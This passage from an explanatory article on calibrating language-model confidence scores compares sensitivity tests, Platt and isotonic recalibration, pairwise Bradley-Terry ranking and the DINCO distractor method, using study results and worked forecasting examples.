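- **Sensitivity:** compare the scores of the most common answer with those of a rival answer. The measure is the average difference between the two groups minus the average difference within the first group, ignoring the sign of the result.

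For example, if two versions of the common answer score 0.80 and 0.84 and the rival scores 0.50, the average difference between the groups is 0.32. The average difference within the first group is 0.02, counting each version's comparison with itself, so the sensitivity is 0.32 − 0.02 = 0.30.

Xia and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, on 4,000 short factual questions. They worded the instruction to answer in ten ways and the request for a confidence rating in seven. The table shows averages over the models. Robustness and stability are standard deviations, so lower is better for both. Platt scaling, explained below, is a correction fitted to past outcomes. The classifier is a small separate model trained to predict whether an answer is right.

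| Score | Change across prompts | Change across equivalent answers | Sensitivity | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token score | 0.084 | 0.027 | 0.194 | 0.287 | 0.729 |
| Token score with Platt scaling | 0.016 | 0.006 | 0.045 | 0.239 | 0.766 |
| Stated confidence | 0.096 | 0.007 | 0.065 | 0.382 | 0.629 |
| P(True) | 0.061 | 0.015 | 0.229 | 0.276 | 0.774 |
| Separate classifier | 0.013 | 0.008 | 0.072 | 0.211 | 0.754 |
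| Random numbers | 0.272 | 0.246 | 0.091 | 0.337 | 0.489 |

Stated confidence changed most with the prompt and hardly changed with the answer. For one answer by GPT-4o about a children's television series, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 depending on how the researchers asked. When they asked Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model for the genre of the sitcom *Amen*, it stated 85% or 95% confidence in every answer it gave, including drama and reggae. The average change across prompts varied widely between models, from 0.051 for Qwen2.5-72B to 0.249 for the smallest OLMo model.

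Rewording the request for a rating changed stated confidence three times as much as rewording the instruction to answer (0.096 against 0.032). Switching between numerical scales, or between "probability" and "certainty", changed the ratings less than switching to phrases such as "highly likely". Therefore, if the wording has to vary, it is safer to keep asking for a number.

Good calibration and ranking don't guarantee sensitivity. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, a score based only on each question's difficulty had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, but a sensitivity of zero.

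The three measures also depend on how widely a score varies. Squeezing all the scores into a narrow range makes them look both robust and insensitive, which is roughly what happened with Platt scaling. Dividing the sensitivity by the change across prompts accounts for this. The ratio is 5.5 for the classifier, 3.8 for P(True), 2.8 for the token score with Platt scaling and 2.3 without it, and 0.7 for stated confidence. By this measure, stated confidence changes less when the meaning of an answer changes than when the prompt is reworded.

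All of these tests can be run without knowing the right answers. But the sensitivity measure doesn't take direction into account, so a confidence score that is higher for wrong answers than for right ones could also pass.

### Correct the numbers with past outcomes

If the score passes these tests and the user has a record of past outcomes, the next step is recalibration. The simplest method is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a number T:

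p′ = σ(log-odds(p)/T)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns log-odds back into a probability. If T is above 1, every probability moves towards 0.5, which corrects overconfidence. Platt scaling also allows a shift in one direction:

p′ = σ(a × log-odds(p) + b)

The user chooses the a and b that minimize the average log score on past questions. Temperature scaling is the special case in which a is 1/T and b is 0. If a is 0.6 and b is −0.2, the forecasts of 0.72 and 0.64 become 0.59 and 0.54. The gap shrinks from 8 percentage points to about 5, but rain still has the higher probability.

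When a is positive, both formulas are increasing functions whatever the value of b, so they preserve the order of their inputs. The AUROC depends only on that order, so it stays the same. *Pinocchio* reports that, on 1,953 answers from recent models, Platt scaling reduced the ECE of stated confidence from 0.299 to 0.034 while the AUROC stayed at 0.610.

Isotonic regression, another common method, fits a step function that never decreases. It can map two different scores to the same value but can't reverse their order. In the same test, it raised the AUROC to 0.644, presumably by merging neighbouring scores that had been in the wrong order. In the study by Xia and colleagues, the token score also has a different AUROC with Platt scaling than without it. A single increasing function couldn't cause that, so they probably used different versions of the token score or fitted more than one function.

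Fitting a separate function for each field can change which of two predictions has the higher probability. Suppose past outcomes show that the model overestimates the probability of weather events and underestimates that of home wins, so the weather function subtracts 0.2 from the log-odds and the football function adds 0.3. The probability of rain then falls from 0.72 to 0.68, and that of the home win rises from 0.64 to 0.71. Comparing probabilities across fields requires calibration within each field, and fitting separate functions is one way to achieve it.

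The evidence for separate functions is mixed:

- Murphy gave each source of questions its own value of b, held close to a common value unless the outcomes clearly supported a difference. In early tests with Kimi K2.5, this raised the Brier index by 0.98 points, compared with 0.72 for a single function. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, there was no clear overall gain.
- *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) fitted Platt scaling separately in three areas of biology. The Brier score fell by 0.077 to 0.102 for four models without special training, but by at most 0.007 for three trained ones. The study averaged the AUROC within areas, so it doesn't show whether comparisons between areas improved.
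- *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) proposes grouping similar items by their text and fitting one function to each cluster, which avoids having to choose the fields by hand.

A correction can require few outcomes. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) found that isotonic regression often worked with 50 labelled answers to mathematics questions. *Pinocchio*'s scorer, which rates other models' answers, needed about 100, which reduced its ECE on four unfamiliar models from 0.259 to 0.076 with Platt scaling and to 0.058 with isotonic regression.

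These figures describe average calibration. Confirming a gap as small as the one between the rain and home-win forecasts still takes about 530 outcomes near each forecast, as calculated earlier.

Corrections also don't always transfer. Ma, Schell and colleagues found that a correction fitted on one dataset or model could work on a second, while a correction fitted on the second failed on the first. The corrections by Dai and colleagues that failed on Kalshi are another example.

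Dai and colleagues had more success with a small language model that reads the question as well as the original forecast. It can correct two identical forecasts differently, so it can change how events rank. It raised the AUROC of Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts from 0.723 to 0.742 and reduced Qwen3-32B's ECE on Kalshi to 0.059. But its training set contained 7,824 resolved questions, together with human forecasts or market prices.

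### Ask the model to compare the two

Comparing its confidence in two answers may be easier for a model than giving a number for each. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang, 2025) turned such comparisons into a ranking.

The model first answers every question. For each question, the researchers then pick several others at random, show the model both questions with its answers, and ask which one it is more confident of having answered correctly. They treat each comparison as a match between two players. The Bradley–Terry model, one of three methods they used to score the players, gives every question a strength s and assumes that

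P(i beats j) = sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ)

A question with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 in 75% of matches. The method finds the strengths that best fit all the results, with a small penalty on extreme strengths. The other two methods, Elo and TrueSkill, update the ratings after every match, and TrueSkill also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

The researchers tested five models on 14 sets of multiple-choice questions. Their main measure was the accuracy of the answers left after discarding the least confident ones, averaged over every possible cut-off. The table shows the gain in percentage points, using the best of the three rating methods for each model.

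| Model | Gain over one stated confidence | Gain over 15 sampled answers with stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 | −0.1 |

Choosing the best rating method afterwards makes the results look slightly better than they are, but the three methods differed by less than half a point for Llama and GPT-4o. The gains were smallest for Claude, whose stated confidence was already good.

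The method did worse on commonsense questions. On one set of them, Llama scored at best 87.0% with comparisons and 92.0% with sampled answers. Some preferences were circular, with the model surer of A than B, of B than C, and of C than A. Asking GPT-4o to reason before choosing lowered its average from 87.2% to 86.8%, because it sometimes invented evidence for both answers. Hiding its answers lowered the average to 81.9%, so its comparisons depended on the answers as well as on the difficulty of the questions.

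Making more comparisons increased the gain over sampling the same number of answers. For Llama, the gain rose from 2.2 points with 5 calls per question to 4.9 with 15. For GPT-4o, it rose from 0.9 points with 5 calls to 1.8 with 10, then stopped rising.

Shrivastava and colleagues rescale the final scores to make the lowest 0 and the highest 1, whatever the model's accuracy, so the scores are not probabilities. They also report results for each question set separately, so the study doesn't show how well a model compares a weather forecast with a football forecast.

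To compare two forecasts, the user can ask the model which event is more likely, but should ask in both orders. *Who can we trust?* (2026) notes that models' choices depend on which option comes first, and corrects for this before fitting the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose a model picks rain 70% of the time when rain comes first and 40% of the time when the home win comes first. The average is 55%, so most of the preference for rain in the 70% figure came from its position.

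Small gaps are also hard to detect with pairwise comparisons. In a synthetic test, *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) found that these comparisons worked best when the underlying scores differed by at least about 10 points. Bradley–Terry rankings were poor when many comparisons ended in a draw.

### Divide by the confidence in rival answers

A high probability is less informative if the model would also give a high probability to a rival answer. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) give the example of a model that has no information about a man called Kang Ji-hwan. It might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate query, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. They suggest that merely including a claim in the prompt makes it more credible to the model,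 especially when the model has little information about the subject.

Their method asks the model for rival answers, gets its confidence in each one separately, and divides the original confidence by the total:

corrected confidence = original confidence / max(1, total confidence)

If the model also gives 30% to 1985, the total is 1.5 and the corrected confidence in 1980 is 0.60/1.5, or 40%. The maximum in the formula keeps the confidence unchanged when the total is below 1, because the list may lack an answer to which the model would give substantial probability. Dividing by the total assumes that the model's confidence in every answer on the list is too high by the same factor.

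Dividing each probability by the total for its question can change which of two answers to different questions ranks higher. Suppose the model gives rain 0.72 and a dry day 0.28, and gives a home win 0.64, a draw 0.35 and an away win 0.61. The weather probabilities add up to 1, so rain stays at 0.72. The match probabilities add up to 1.60, so the home win falls to 0.64/1.60, or 0.40, and rain still ranks higher. If the model instead gave a dry day 0.68 and the three match results added up to 1, rain would fall to 0.72/1.40, or 0.51, and rank below the home win, which would stay at 0.64.

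Open questions need an extra step, because some of the rival answers may mean the same thing or may not contradict the original answer. A second model estimates how likely each problem is, and the method gives the affected rivals less weight in the total. The full method, called DINCO, then averages the corrected confidence with the share of sampled answers that agree with the original. If the corrected confidence is 0.40 and three of five sampled answers agree, the result is 0.50.

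The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA and for GPT-4.1 on the harder SimpleQA. The original confidence is P(True).

| Score | Qwen3-8B: ECE | Qwen3-8B: AUROC | GPT-4.1: ECE | GPT-4.1: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.240 | 0.817 | 0.547 | 0.644 |
| Sampled agreement, ten answers | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.220 | 0.750 |
| P(True) divided by the total | 0.171 | 0.853 | 0.164 | 0.729 |
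| DINCO | 0.097 | 0.879 | 0.089 | 0.786 |

On average, DINCO's ECE was 0.077 lower than the best existing method's on TriviaQA and 0.092 lower on SimpleQA. DINCO improved ranking, measured by AUROC, less consistently. For GPT-4.1, the string probability of the answer had an AUROC of 0.800, slightly above DINCO's. Removing the step that discounts overlapping rivals cut the AUROC for Qwen3-8B from 0.879 to 0.810.

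Users without access to token probabilities gain less from DINCO. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also tested a version that uses stated confidence instead of P(True). Its AUROC for GPT-4.1 was 0.605, well below the 0.750 for sampled agreement, although its ECE was lower (0.161 against 0.220). Someone who wants to know which of two answers is more likely to be right might therefore do better to count how many sampled answers match each one.

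### When there are no outcomes

Every method here except recalibration can be used without knowing outcomes, as can the coherence checks described earlier. These methods and checks can show when a gap between two probabilities comes from noise, wording or a tendency to accept any claim, but they can't show that events given 0.72 happen more often than events given 0.64.

Correcting a model's probabilities without fitting the correction to outcomes can make them worse. Yuan, Alur and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT-5.1's forecasts with a factor set in advance. The Brier score got 1.7% worse, and violations of the rule that the probabilities of exclusive options must add up to 1 grew by 28%.

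Users can often collect outcomes for short-term forecasts themselves. Weather and football questions resolve within days, so a few months of forecasts with the same prompt would produce a usable record. Older questions are less suitable because the model may have seen the results in training.

The table shows roughly what each method costs for two questions.

| Method | Queries | Past outcomes |
|---|---|---|
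| Five wordings of each question | 10 | None |
| Three tests of stated confidence | About 30 for each test question, once for each kind of score | None |
| Recalibration | One for each past question, then none | 50 to 100 for average calibration, hundreds per field for a small gap |
| Direct comparison | 2 for one pair in both orders, or 5 to 15 per question for a ranking | None |
| DINCO | About 20, plus short queries to rate the rivals | None |

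DINCO takes 32% more computation than measuring agreement among ten sampled answers per question. In the test with Qwen3-8B, the agreement method was worse calibrated than DINCO even when it used 100 samples per question.

With about 20 queries, a user could ask for the probabilities of rain and a home win in five wordings each, ask which is likelier in three wordings with the events in both orders, and ask once each for the probabilities of a dry day, a draw and an away win. If rain has the higher average probability but the home win comes out likelier in direct comparisons, repeating the same queries will measure that disagreement more precisely but won't resolve it.
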